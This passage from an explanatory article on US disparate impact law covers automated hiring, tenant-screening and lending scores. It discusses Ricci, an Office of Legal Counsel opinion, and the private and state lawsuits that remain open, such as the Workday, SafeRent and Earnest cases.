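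An employer that knows only that its selection-rate ratio is 0.78 and that 0.8 would avoid scrutiny has an incentive to adjust the number without asking whether its hiring test is any good. A crude statistical threshold encourages this more than the full legal test does, because the full legal test lets an employer keep a procedure it can justify.

But *Ricci* is also part of the answer, because New Haven lost. The Supreme Court held that an employer cannot discard test results because of race unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, as the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges in a footnote. The law therefore already prohibits the worst response to a disparity. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

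Before launch, pymetrics rejected models that failed the four-fifths rule. This resembles designing a fair exam more than throwing out results, because no one had earned a promotion or an interview under the rejected models. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, a developer could be sued for searching for a less discriminatory model, the kind of alternative at issue in the third step.

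Critics also argue that a test requiring signs of intent would add little to the existing ban on intentional discrimination, although *Griggs* and the 1991 law were meant to reach further. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that the proposal could narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers to housing. The critics have the better case on automated scores. A landlord who corrects a score that fails to account for housing vouchers is not balancing tenants by race, and without disparate impact claims, a company with no discriminatory motive would have much less reason to find the mistake.

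### What private plaintiffs and states can still enforce

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts, and agencies cannot repeal Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims about hiring. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but they can sue even if it declines to act. Tenants can go straight to court, whatever HUD decides about its regulation. The Workday case continued through all these changes, and the court's June 2026 ruling came within two weeks of the opinion.

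Private lawsuits are a limited substitute for a federal agency. Louis had several legal organisations behind her, and her case still took more than two years to settle. Most rejected applicants cannot show that a score caused their rejection, and a single refusal is rarely worth enough money to interest a lawyer. Employers may also cite the opinion in court, and judges persuaded by its reasoning could narrow the test even if Congress does nothing. This is a serious possibility because the opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that required a strong inference of intentional discrimination in voting rights cases.

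Some state laws go further than federal law. The tenants in the SafeRent case also sued under Massachusetts law, which prohibits landlords from discriminating against people with housing vouchers. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that in September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care.

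Massachusetts had already used these powers against a lender's model. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state's allegations. The state alleged, among other things, that a score Earnest used put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by counting the average default rate at an applicant's college. Applicants could therefore have lost points because other students at their college had defaulted.

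Such cases protect people only in states that bring them, and federal officials may try to stop them. Executive Order 14281 also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, or whether those laws are unconstitutional.
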